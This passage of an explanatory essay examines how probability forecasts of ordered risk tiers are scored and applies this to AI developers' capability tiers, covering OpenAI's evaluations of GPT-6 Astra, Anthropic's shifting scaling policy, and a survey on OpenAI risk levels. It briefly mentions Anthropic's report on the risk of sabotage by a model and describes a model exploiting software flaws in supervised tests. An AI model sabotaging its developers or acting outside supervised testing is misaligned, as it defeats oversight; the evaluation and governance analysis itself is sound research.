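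To show why this mattered, they invented five matches, each with two competing forecasts and a result. In one, the home team wins. Both forecasts gave a home win a 60% chance, but the first gave a draw 30% and an away win 10%, while the second gave a draw 10% and an away win 30%. Both forecasts get the same Brier score and the same log score. The RPS, divided by the number of thresholds, which is two, is 0.085 for the first and 0.125 for the second.

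In Constantinou and Fenton's most controversial example, the home team wins. One forecast gave 50% to a home win, 45% to a draw and 5% to an away win, and the other gave 55%, 10% and 35%. They prefer the first forecast, although it gave the result a lower probability, because it would have been more useful to someone betting that the home team wouldn't lose. The RPS also ranks the first forecast higher, unlike the Brier and log scores.

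Organizers of geopolitical forecasting tournaments have also counted distance. The volunteers whose forecasts Friedman and colleagues rounded belonged to the Good Judgment Project, one of the teams in the ACE program, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe how ACE scored forecasts. It used the Brier score for questions with unordered answers and an ordered version, which is the RPS divided by the number of thresholds, for questions with ordered answers. Of the 76 questions they analysed, 21% had ordered answers.

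### The case against

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues that the five invented matches prove nothing, because a single result can't show which of two forecasts was better. If a home win really has a 90% chance and a draw 10%, a forecast with exactly those numbers is perfect, but a forecast that gives the home win 100% will score better nine times out of ten.

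Wheatcroft also answers the betting example, arguing that someone who wants to bet that the home team won't lose should score the forecasts on that yes/no question, not build one possible use into the score for all three results. The two forecasts in the published example also score so closely that moving 3 percentage points from the draw to the away win in Constantinou and Fenton's preferred forecast gives the other the better RPS.

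Wheatcroft also tests how quickly each score identifies the better forecaster. In each simulation, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the other doesn't, and the scorer picks whichever has the better average score after a given number of matches. All three scores are proper, so each identifies the better forecaster given enough matches.

The log score generally needed the fewest matches. In a second experiment, Wheatcroft took realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches. When the two forecasters were hard to tell apart, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they differed more, the log score still tended to do best, but the other two performed about equally well.

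One of the invented matches shows why the RPS can be slower. In Wheatcroft's version, both forecasts give a home win a 60% chance, but one gives a draw 25% and an away win 15%, and the other reverses those two. A home win isn't evidence for either forecast, because both gave it the same probability. But whenever the home team wins, the RPS gives a better score to the forecast with the higher draw probability, which adds noise that only averages out over many matches. For this pair, the RPS needs roughly 60% more matches than the log score to identify the better forecaster with the same confidence.

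The log score had an advantage in this kind of test because it favors the forecaster who gave the actual results, taken together, a higher probability. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and either is equally likely to be, no other method picks the right one more often, apart from the handling of ties. Real forecasters are never exactly right, and Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast a scorer should prefer.

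The log score is also the easiest to interpret. A forecaster whose average log score is 0.69 lower than another's typically gave the outcome twice the probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects the score with betting returns. Someone who knows that an event has a 60% chance and repeatedly bets the ideal fraction of their money on it at even odds grows their money by about 2% per bet on average. That growth rate equals the difference between their expected log score and that of someone who thinks the chance is 50%.

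### A reversal

These two forecasts for the worked table's four tiers show what the dispute is about. The outcome is High.

| Score | 5% Low, 45% Medium, 45% High, 5% Critical | 50% Low, 50% High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brier | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic | 0.799 | 0.693 |
| RPS | 0.255 | 0.500 |

The second forecast does better on the Brier and log scores because it assigned High a slightly higher probability. The first does much better on the RPS because it assigned a 95% probability to Medium or above, compared with 50% for the second.

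If the scorer merges Low and Medium, the second forecast wins on the RPS too, by 0.2500 to 0.2525. The first forecaster's RPS advantage came entirely from the threshold between those two tiers. The log scores don't change, because the merger doesn't affect the High tier. Under the RPS, then, the designer of the scale partly determines who wins.

If the tiers divide a measured quantity, such as wind speed, forecasters can give probabilities for the quantity itself. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation for the scoringrules software package, explains that the continuous version of the RPS then adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. This score no longer depends on the tiers, but the measurement scale still matters. Measuring rainfall on a logarithmic scale instead of in millimetres gives more weight to differences between small amounts, and can change which forecaster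 scores better.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for local scores partly because nonlocal scores can produce what it calls "unfortunate" evaluations. An example with tiers is easy to construct. If the outcome is High, a forecast of 50% Medium and 50% Critical has an RPS of 0.50, even though it gave High no chance. A forecast of 60% Low and 40% High scores worse, at 0.72.

That ranking is easier to defend for risk tiers than for football, however, because preparations for neighbouring tiers overlap. Wheatcroft looks only at the outcome's probability because a higher one would have left people better prepared. In football, a bet on a draw pays nothing if the home team wins, but a hospital that prepares for a Critical emergency is also ready for a High one. The forecast of 50% Medium and 50% Critical would probably have led the hospital to prepare more than the forecast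 that put 60% on Low.

The RPS also suits forecasts that many people use for different decisions, because the squared error at a threshold is twice the FIRM charge averaged over every possible value of α. The log score is more useful when there is limited data for choosing between forecasting methods, or when very small probabilities matter. If a Critical event occurs, the squared error at that threshold is 0.980 for a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and 0.9998 for one who gave it 0.01%, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

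A single forecast of zero can make a forecaster's average log score infinite, so a scorer who uses the log score should tell forecasters in advance the lowest probability they may give. There is little reason not to publish both scores, since they use only the same four numbers and the outcome.

### How a proper score can still flatter

Proper scores encourage honest reports, but they don't show whether the forecaster knew much. The worked forecast that put 60% on Medium when the outcome was High had an RPS of 0.1675. That looks close to the perfect score of 0, but it is worse than the 0.125 that someone with no knowledge would have scored by giving every tier 25%.

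Dividing by the number of thresholds makes this worse on long scales. Suppose the designer adds six higher tiers that nobody thinks the outcome could reach. The forecaster correctly gives them no chance, so the total stays at 0.5025, but there are now nine thresholds and the average falls to 0.056. The empty cellulite grades raised AC2 in much the same way.

Easy questions have a similar effect. In the ACE tournaments, competitors updated their forecasts every day, and Merkle and Hartman's questions stayed open for 118 days on average. Suppose an event happens on the hundredth day of a question. A forecaster gives it a 30% chance for the first ten days, then 99% for the other 90 because the news has made the outcome obvious. The squared error is 0.49 on each of the first ten days and 0.0001 on each of the rest, for an average of 0.049. The average is low mostly because the question stayed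 open so long after the answer became clear.

Comparisons between competitors are still fair if everyone answers the same questions on the same days. The average is misleading when someone quotes it by itself or compares it with an average from other questions.

### Skill against a baseline

The usual remedy is a skill score, which compares a forecast's score with a baseline's. For probability forecasts, the natural baseline assigns every case the base rate of each tier. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, describes this comparison for climate forecasts, where the baseline is often climatology, the long-run frequency of each category.

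The assessor in the worked table gave only labels. The scorer can convert each label into a forecast by assigning 100% probability to that tier, or by using how often each tier occurred among the cases with that label. For example, of the 38 cases labelled Medium, 12 were Low, 16 Medium, 9 High and 1 Critical, so the second method gives each of them a forecast of 32% Low, 42% Medium, 24% High and 3% Critical.

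| Threshold | Base rates | Labels as certainties | Labels as probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium or above | 0.2500 | 0.2200 | 0.1613 |
| High or above | 0.1600 | 0.1400 | 0.1004 |
| Critical | 0.0475 | 0.0500 | 0.0372 |
| RPS | 0.4575 | 0.4100 | 0.2989 |
| Skill | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The assessor's judgements are the same in the last two columns. They barely beat the base rates when they are treated as certain, and they do worse than the base rates at the Critical threshold. Spreading the probability over the tiers more than triples the skill. This improvement is somewhat exaggerated, because the probabilities come from the same 100 cases they are used to score. A fair test would take them from earlier cases.

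Where tiers rarely change, the scorer should also compare forecasters with a no-change baseline. Suppose 90% of hazards stay in the same tier from one year to the next and 10% move up by one. A no-change baseline that gives each hazard a 90% chance of staying and a 10% chance of moving up has an average RPS of 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.08 has a skill of 0.83 against a base-rate baseline that scores 0.4575, as in the worked table, but only 0.11 against the no-change baseline.

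Awarding prizes by skill score can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities slightly different from the ones they believe, especially when there are few questions. This happens because a skill score divides the forecaster's score by the baseline's, and both depend on the same outcomes. Subtracting the forecaster's score from the baseline's avoids this problem.

### Weighting the thresholds

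The plain RPS counts every threshold equally, but a scorer can multiply each squared error by a weight, as in FIRM. The score stays proper because forecasters still minimize their expected penalty at each threshold by reporting the probability they believe.

With the same weights as in the FIRM example (1, 2 and 4), the worked table's base rates score 0.760 and the assessor's probabilities score 0.511, which gives the probabilities a skill of 0.33. The labels treated as certainties have a skill of only 0.08, because errors at the top now count for more.

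The weights must be attached to the thresholds between tiers, not to the outcomes. If an agency scores only the cases that turned out to be Critical, for example, it gives every other outcome a weight of zero, and its forecasters do best by always giving Critical a 100% chance. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

A milder version of this problem affects scores that adjust for rare tiers. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* proposes a balanced form of the RPS so that common difficulty levels don't dominate the score. If each true tier in the worked table gets the same total weight, a Critical case counts ten times as much as a Low one. A forecaster who knows only the base rates then scores best on average by reporting 25% for every tier, including Critical, whose true chance is 5%. Balancing can help researchers check that a model hasn't ignored the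 rare levels, but it is a poor way to reward people for honest probabilities.

### Calibration at each threshold

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. The labels in the worked table are badly calibrated if treated as certainties, because only 71% of the 14 cases that the assessor placed at High or above belonged there.

Calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who gives every case the base rates is perfectly calibrated and can't tell one case from another. The Brier score captures both qualities:

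Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate. Miscalibration measures how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and discrimination measures how much those frequencies differ between groups of cases that got different forecasts. Since the RPS is a sum of Brier scores, a scorer can calculate all three quantities at each threshold.

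Merkle and Hartman adapted this method to tournaments with many kinds of question and tried it on four ACE forecasting systems, here in order of their overall scores:

| System | Overall score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| System 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| System 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |
| System 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |

System 1 was the best at separating likely events from unlikely ones, but it came last overall because its probabilities were the worst calibrated. If it had been as well calibrated as System 2, it would have scored about 0.31 and come first. Its developers could probably have gained more by adjusting its probabilities than by looking for better information.

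Pooling the thresholds of ordered tiers can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of Medium or above in 100 cases, and 45 of them reach it. The forecaster also gives a 30% chance of Critical in another 100 cases, and 15 reach it. Together, 60 of the 200 events occur, which matches the 30% forecast, but the forecaster underestimated the chance of Medium or above and overestimated the chance of Critical.

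Checking the top threshold separately takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives Critical a 5% chance 20 times and it never occurs, the forecasts may still be calibrated, since a true rate of 5% would produce that result 36% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 10% takes nearly 200 such forecasts.

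## How AI developers place models in capability tiers

No instrument can confirm an AI model's capability tier, so anyone scoring a forecast about it usually has to look up what the developer announced. The developer assigns the tier in several steps, and choices at each step affect the result.

### From a description to a decision

OpenAI starts by describing each tier in words. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can meaningfully help "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

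Nobody can safely test the High description directly, because that would mean watching novices try to make a weapon, so OpenAI tests the model on the hardest part of the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how it tested Astra, which was released in September 2026. OpenAI assumed that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the kind learned through practice, and gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached the tier.

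| Test | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' consensus answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

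Astra refuses some dangerous questions, so its raw scores can understate its capability. The adjusted scores in the last column count every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit. Astra crosses two of the four indicative thresholds on its raw scores and three on its adjusted scores.

The third is the test of tacit knowledge, where the scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. If OpenAI had excluded the refused questions, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44 (86%), which is also above the threshold.

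OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It noted that two of the three tests Astra passed may be close to saturated, meaning recent models score too well for the tests to be informative. It also noted that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion.

Four other tests covered the Critical threshold, mostly by asking the model to predict how proteins and viruses behave. Astra fell short on all of them, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. OpenAI said the indicative thresholds for three of these tests were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

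OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. This makes sense if the test is easier than the real task. A model that can't find the mistake in a lab protocol probably can't guide a novice through an entire project, but one that finds it might still be a poor guide.

The same document treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might bring out more. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find it. To rule out a tier, testers need an easy enough test and a thorough enough search for the ability. For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse.

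The scores then go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, this group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which might include outside experts or laboratory studies. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

The group also has to judge how far to trust the scores. For example, Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about the older flaws in training, so it built a new test from flaws that became public later. It also retired a protein test after finding that a variable name revealed how many of the five options were correct.

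### A scale with three tiers

OpenAI's scale also included Low and Medium until April 2025, when OpenAI dropped both names because they played no part in its decisions. That leaves three tiers: below High, High and Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses three tiers for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and its upper two closely match High and Critical.

Merging tiers that lead to the same action is reasonable, but it leaves only three tiers, and near-miss credit is useless with so few. The table below shows OpenAI's decisions for four recent models. The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the last two from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

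| Model | Released | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

Always answering "High" would be right for 6 of these 12 decisions and within one tier for all 12.

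### When a developer cannot rule out a tier

Developers sometimes place a model in a higher tier because they can't rule out that it has the capabilities the tier is meant for. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. It had not applied these safeguards to any earlier model, and it had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold that calls for them. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached that threshold, as it had for earlier models.

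OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry that summer, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, and did the same with gpt-5-thinking. On a page archived on the tracking site ConductAtlas, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious.

OpenAI announced that it was uncertain about Astra's cyber abilities before it announced a conclusion. In July 2026, it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High because that model could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on its own. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements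 and monitored all uses in which Astra acted as an agent.

By September 1, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had more evidence and believed that Astra did meet the threshold for its Critical level. In tests that OpenAI's experts supervised, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 as its first model at that level.

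Astra's tiers in cybersecurity and biology therefore mean different things. OpenAI believes that the model has the ability described in the cybersecurity tier, but it assigned the biology tier as a precaution. The system card's summary describes Astra as reaching both levels, and readers learn only from the detailed section that the biology tier is precautionary.

This matters to anyone who uses the tiers to score an assessor. Suppose a developer treats ten models as Critical because it estimates that each has a 20% chance of being Critical. If those estimates are right, about two of the ten are Critical. An assessor who knew the truth would agree with the developer on only those two, while one who called every model Critical would agree on all ten.

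An assessor's agreement with a precautionary tier shows how well they predict the developer's caution. Such predictions are useful for anticipating which safeguards a model will have, but they are poor evidence that the assessor can judge what models can do.

The FIRM rule for weather warnings would make a developer's caution explicit. A developer that treats a model as Critical whenever the chance that it is Critical exceeds 10% counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. OpenAI's August statement gives no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 5% or a 40% chance.

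### Safety margins and tolerance bands

One example OpenAI gives of a safety margin is treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model is. Developers apply a margin before deciding, to make dangerous mistakes less likely. A tolerance band also allows for error, but scorers apply it after the decision, and it excuses mistakes in both directions.

Suppose the threshold on a test is 100 points, and a model's measured scores are normally distributed around its true level with a standard deviation of 5 points. One model's true level is 104 and another's is 96. A developer using a margin of 8 points treats any score of 92 or more as over the threshold.

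| Method | Model at 104 treated as below | Model at 96 treated as above | Reported accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No margin, exact scoring | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| 8-point margin, exact scoring | 1% | 79% | 60% |
| No margin, one-tier tolerance band | 21% | 21% | 100% |

The margin nearly eliminates the dangerous error but lowers the reported accuracy. The band raises reported accuracy to 100%, but the developer still releases the more capable model without the extra safeguards 21% of the time. A company that wanted its tiers to look accurate would have a reason to drop the margin.

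Margins can also burden users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for people doing defensive security work. If a model is actually below the threshold, its users put up with that friction for little benefit.

OpenAI's overall margin is hard to estimate. Counting refusals as successes and treating doubtful cases as crossing the threshold both make the process more cautious. But most of the indicative thresholds for High in biology require a model to do as well as the top fifth of experts, and a novice might get meaningful help from a model that does worse. This could reduce or eliminate the margin.

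### Anthropic's doubts about levels

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, called for a 6× safety buffer. This meant, roughly, that a model cleared by Anthropic's tests should be at least a sixfold increase in scale away from the threshold.

A buffer of this kind has to be larger than the growth between rounds of tests, or a model could cross the threshold before anyone checks. The October 2024 version called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

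But Anthropic couldn't measure the buffer reliably. It admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6× figure, and had relied on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

The new policy dropped the figure. According to its changelog, Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling would add.

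In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next AI Safety Level by the time it developed models at the current one. It had come to doubt that capability thresholds fall into natural groups. For example, a model might be dangerous in biology well before it could automate AI research, so a single series of levels would have to group abilities that emerge at different times. In the same update, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two.

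By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short, but wrote that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required a similar analysis for any model that crossed AI R&D-4. Someone who looked only at the tier would have missed that Anthropic was already taking some of the precautions meant for the next tier.

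Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The 2026 versions still use AI Safety Levels for the safeguards on existing models. For future abilities, Anthropic found that listing specific controls in advance was too rigid, and it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

The policy still has capability thresholds, but their definitions keep changing. Anthropic revised the one for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI development does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. A reader could reasonably have taken "dramatic acceleration" to include that case.

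### The case for tiers

Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, which is a drawback of its more flexible approach. Fixed tiers leave less room for such differences. A company that has said in advance which abilities require which safeguards will find it harder to decide, once it has a model ready to sell, that those abilities are less dangerous than it thought.

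Staff also use tiers to decide when to act, since a test score alone doesn't specify a response. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical cyber ability by April 2025 and used essentially the same wording for Astra in August 2026. It announced the pause and the stricter controls the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical.

A written trigger still leaves room for interpretation. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI called for a halt to further development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, the company paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter controls. This fits the 2025 text if those controls count as adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

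### Looking for a reference standard

Cybersecurity comes closest to having an independent check on a model's tier, because people can test whether an attack works and the software's maintainers can confirm the flaw. One working attack can prove an ability, but a model may still have that ability after any number of failed attempts. It is therefore easier to show later that a tier was too low than that it was too high. If a model rated High in biology never helps anyone make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been capable enough.

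Outside testers can provide a second opinion. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

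OpenAI's own experts got a different result on hardened software. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. It then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

These results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet, and the two tests may have used different targets. But the Critical threshold depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", and an assessor who had only Irregular's results might well have chosen High. The system card doesn't report a tier from Irregular, so it can't show whether OpenAI and Irregular would have agreed.

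The nonprofit SecureBio ran the same virology test as OpenAI on a pre-release version of Astra. It reported a score of 57.8%, leaving out the questions that the model refused. OpenAI's figures imply a score of about 60% if refusals are left out there too. Both scores are far above the indicative threshold of 31%. But this shows only that two teams can get similar scores on one test. They could still disagree about whether such a score means that a novice would get meaningful help.

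Uplift studies address that question more directly. Researchers give one group of people access to a model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how well the groups do on harmless tasks that require similar skills. This can take many participants. If 10% of novices would succeed without the model and 20% with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

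If an uplift study found that a model doubled the success rate, researchers would still have to decide whether that increase is "meaningful". The study could serve as a reasonable reference standard if the developer had said beforehand how large an increase would cross the threshold. Otherwise, two experts could accept the same result and still choose different tiers.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements with its risk reports. A full review is required if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of a report, though that review may be private. The reviewers read Anthropic's reasoning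 before giving their own, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two essay graders who never see each other's marks.

A better comparison would have assessors choose a tier before seeing the developer's choice, and they would all need to use the same definitions. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology by helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat, while Anthropic's nearest equivalent requires a model to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model could plausibly meet the first threshold but not the second.

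Developers release only a few frontier models a year, so collecting even 100 cases would take a long time. Asking assessors for a probability at each threshold would provide more data per model and record how sure each assessor was. OpenAI's three risk categories have two thresholds each, which would give six judgements per model.

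## Forecasting when AI will reach a risk tier

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 1.1 of the Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies to every risk for which a developer has defined tiers. Developers that sign the Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

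Developers may give the estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. But Measure 1.1 includes no method for scoring the estimates once the outcome is known.

Outsiders can't score unpublished estimates of when AI will reach a tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as the public summary that the Code calls for, sets out the tiers without dates. OpenAI may have sent estimates to the European AI Office, which must keep such information confidential. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a section for the timelines. METR also advises developers to define at least one tier beyond what their models can already do. OpenAI's public scale for cyber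 risk no longer seems to have one, because its top tier closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI believes GPT-6 Astra has reached.

OpenAI has made looser forecasts in public. In early 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future. That June, according to Fortune (2025), its executives expected upcoming models to reach High soon. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High that summer, so the warnings were useful. But "soon" has no date or probability, so a scorer could have counted almost any later announcement as a success.

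### A survey on OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected numerical forecasts in a survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. It asked people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025, including whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels in four areas. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. The 421 respondents were mostly recruited through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample was not representative of the public.

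| Risk area | Level at the start | Level in the question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or higher | 40% | Void |

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), an earlier write-up, gives different starting levels from the table, with CBRN at Low and cybersecurity at Medium. That can't be right, because the cybersecurity question was whether a model would reach "Medium or higher", and the answer would have been yes before anyone made a forecast. The questions make sense only with the levels in the table, so the write-up probably swapped the two. The Metaculus versions of the questions have the same wording as the survey.

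The mistake would matter when testing a forecast of no change. With the starting levels from the earlier write-up, that forecast would have been right about cybersecurity, and CBRN would have had to rise two tiers instead of one.

### When the scale changes before the answer

In April 2025, a few months after the survey closed, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium tiers and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, so the persuasion question became void.

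The cybersecurity and autonomy questions could still be resolved because OpenAI's models had reached Medium on the old scale. Deep Research, an AI research tool, had reached it in cybersecurity, and a model called o3-mini had reached it in autonomy. If OpenAI had changed the scale a few months earlier, or the models had reached Medium a little later, there would have been no Medium level left to report.

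The CBRN question was harder to settle. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve it as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked only biological and chemical risks and had changed the definitions. By the end of the year, they had resolved it as yes.

There is a good case for that decision, because a model that meets the new definition of High would almost certainly have met the old one. Under the old definition, a model could reach High by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI moved the first ability to Critical and kept a version of the second at High.

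OpenAI's High rating in biology was a precaution, but the question was about what the company would report, so the rating arguably counts. Epoch AI suggests that GPT-5.2 seems to have actually met the threshold.

### Scoring the three answers

Epoch AI calls the survey's record on risk levels mixed because the median probability was above 50% for two of the three increases and below 50% for the third. Turning the probabilities into tiers makes the forecasters look better, assuming that each area rose exactly one tier and that a probability above 50% counts as predicting a rise.

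| Forecast | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Autonomy | Exactly right | Within one tier |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Survey median | Medium | Medium | Medium | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| No change | Low | Medium | Low | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Outcome | Medium | High | Medium | | |

The survey's 100% within-one accuracy is not evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecast of no change also scores 100% without getting any tier exactly right. The survey's two exact answers are weak evidence too. Its median forecasts translate into Medium for all three risks, so someone who always answered Medium would have done just as well.

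The assumption that risk rose one tier is weakest for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no Medium tier by the end of 2025, and Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company was planning that December as though new models could pose a High risk. If a scorer counted that as reaching High, cybersecurity would have risen two tiers. The survey would still score 100% within one tier, but the no-change forecast would drop to two out of three.

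The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs only the original probabilities and the yes/no answers. All three answers were yes, so the mean is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.2575

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the survey. The log score gives the same order, with 0.715 for the survey and 0.693 for always answering 50%.

Almost all of this depends on the CBRN question, as the next table shows.

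| How the CBRN question resolves | Mean Brier score | Skill against always 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 0.258 | −0.03 |
| Void | 0.141 | 0.44 |
| No | 0.124 | 0.50 |

The same forecasts therefore look useless or quite skilful depending on how one person interpreted a single definition. The void question on persuasion could also have changed the result. If OpenAI had kept that category and its level hadn't risen, the survey's mean score over four questions would have been 0.233, better than a constant forecast of 50%.

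Three medians are too few to show whether the forecasters had any skill. A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. Even if the survey's three probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, the survey would still get a worse Brier score than the constant 50% forecast about 40% of the time by chance.

Forecasters' written reasons are better evidence of a mistake. According to Epoch AI, many correctly argued that models would struggle to develop truly novel threats, but didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI thinks some also overestimated OpenAI's incentive to underreport risks. Those people were forecasting the company's behaviour as well as its models' abilities, as the questions required.

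### The no-change baseline

Predicting no change is a natural baseline for risk tiers, because a developer's latest tier is public and a forecaster can just copy it. This baseline did very badly on the survey, but it would have done better in 2026. Of its three tiers, OpenAI raised only cybersecurity between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and only AI self-improvement between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Predicting no change both times would have been exactly right in four of six predictions and within one tier in all six.

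As long as models rise one tier at a time, a forecast of no change from one model to the next is always within one tier, so it scores 100% when near misses count as correct. Forecasters therefore get no extra credit for predicting a rise, which is what most readers of these forecasts want to know about.

For probability forecasts, the baseline should give each tier some chance of rising. A forecaster who was certain of no change would have scored 1, the worst possible Brier score, on each of the survey's three resolved questions. One who gave each tier a one-in-three chance of rising would have scored 0.44. Against that baseline, the survey's skill is 0.42 instead of −0.03.

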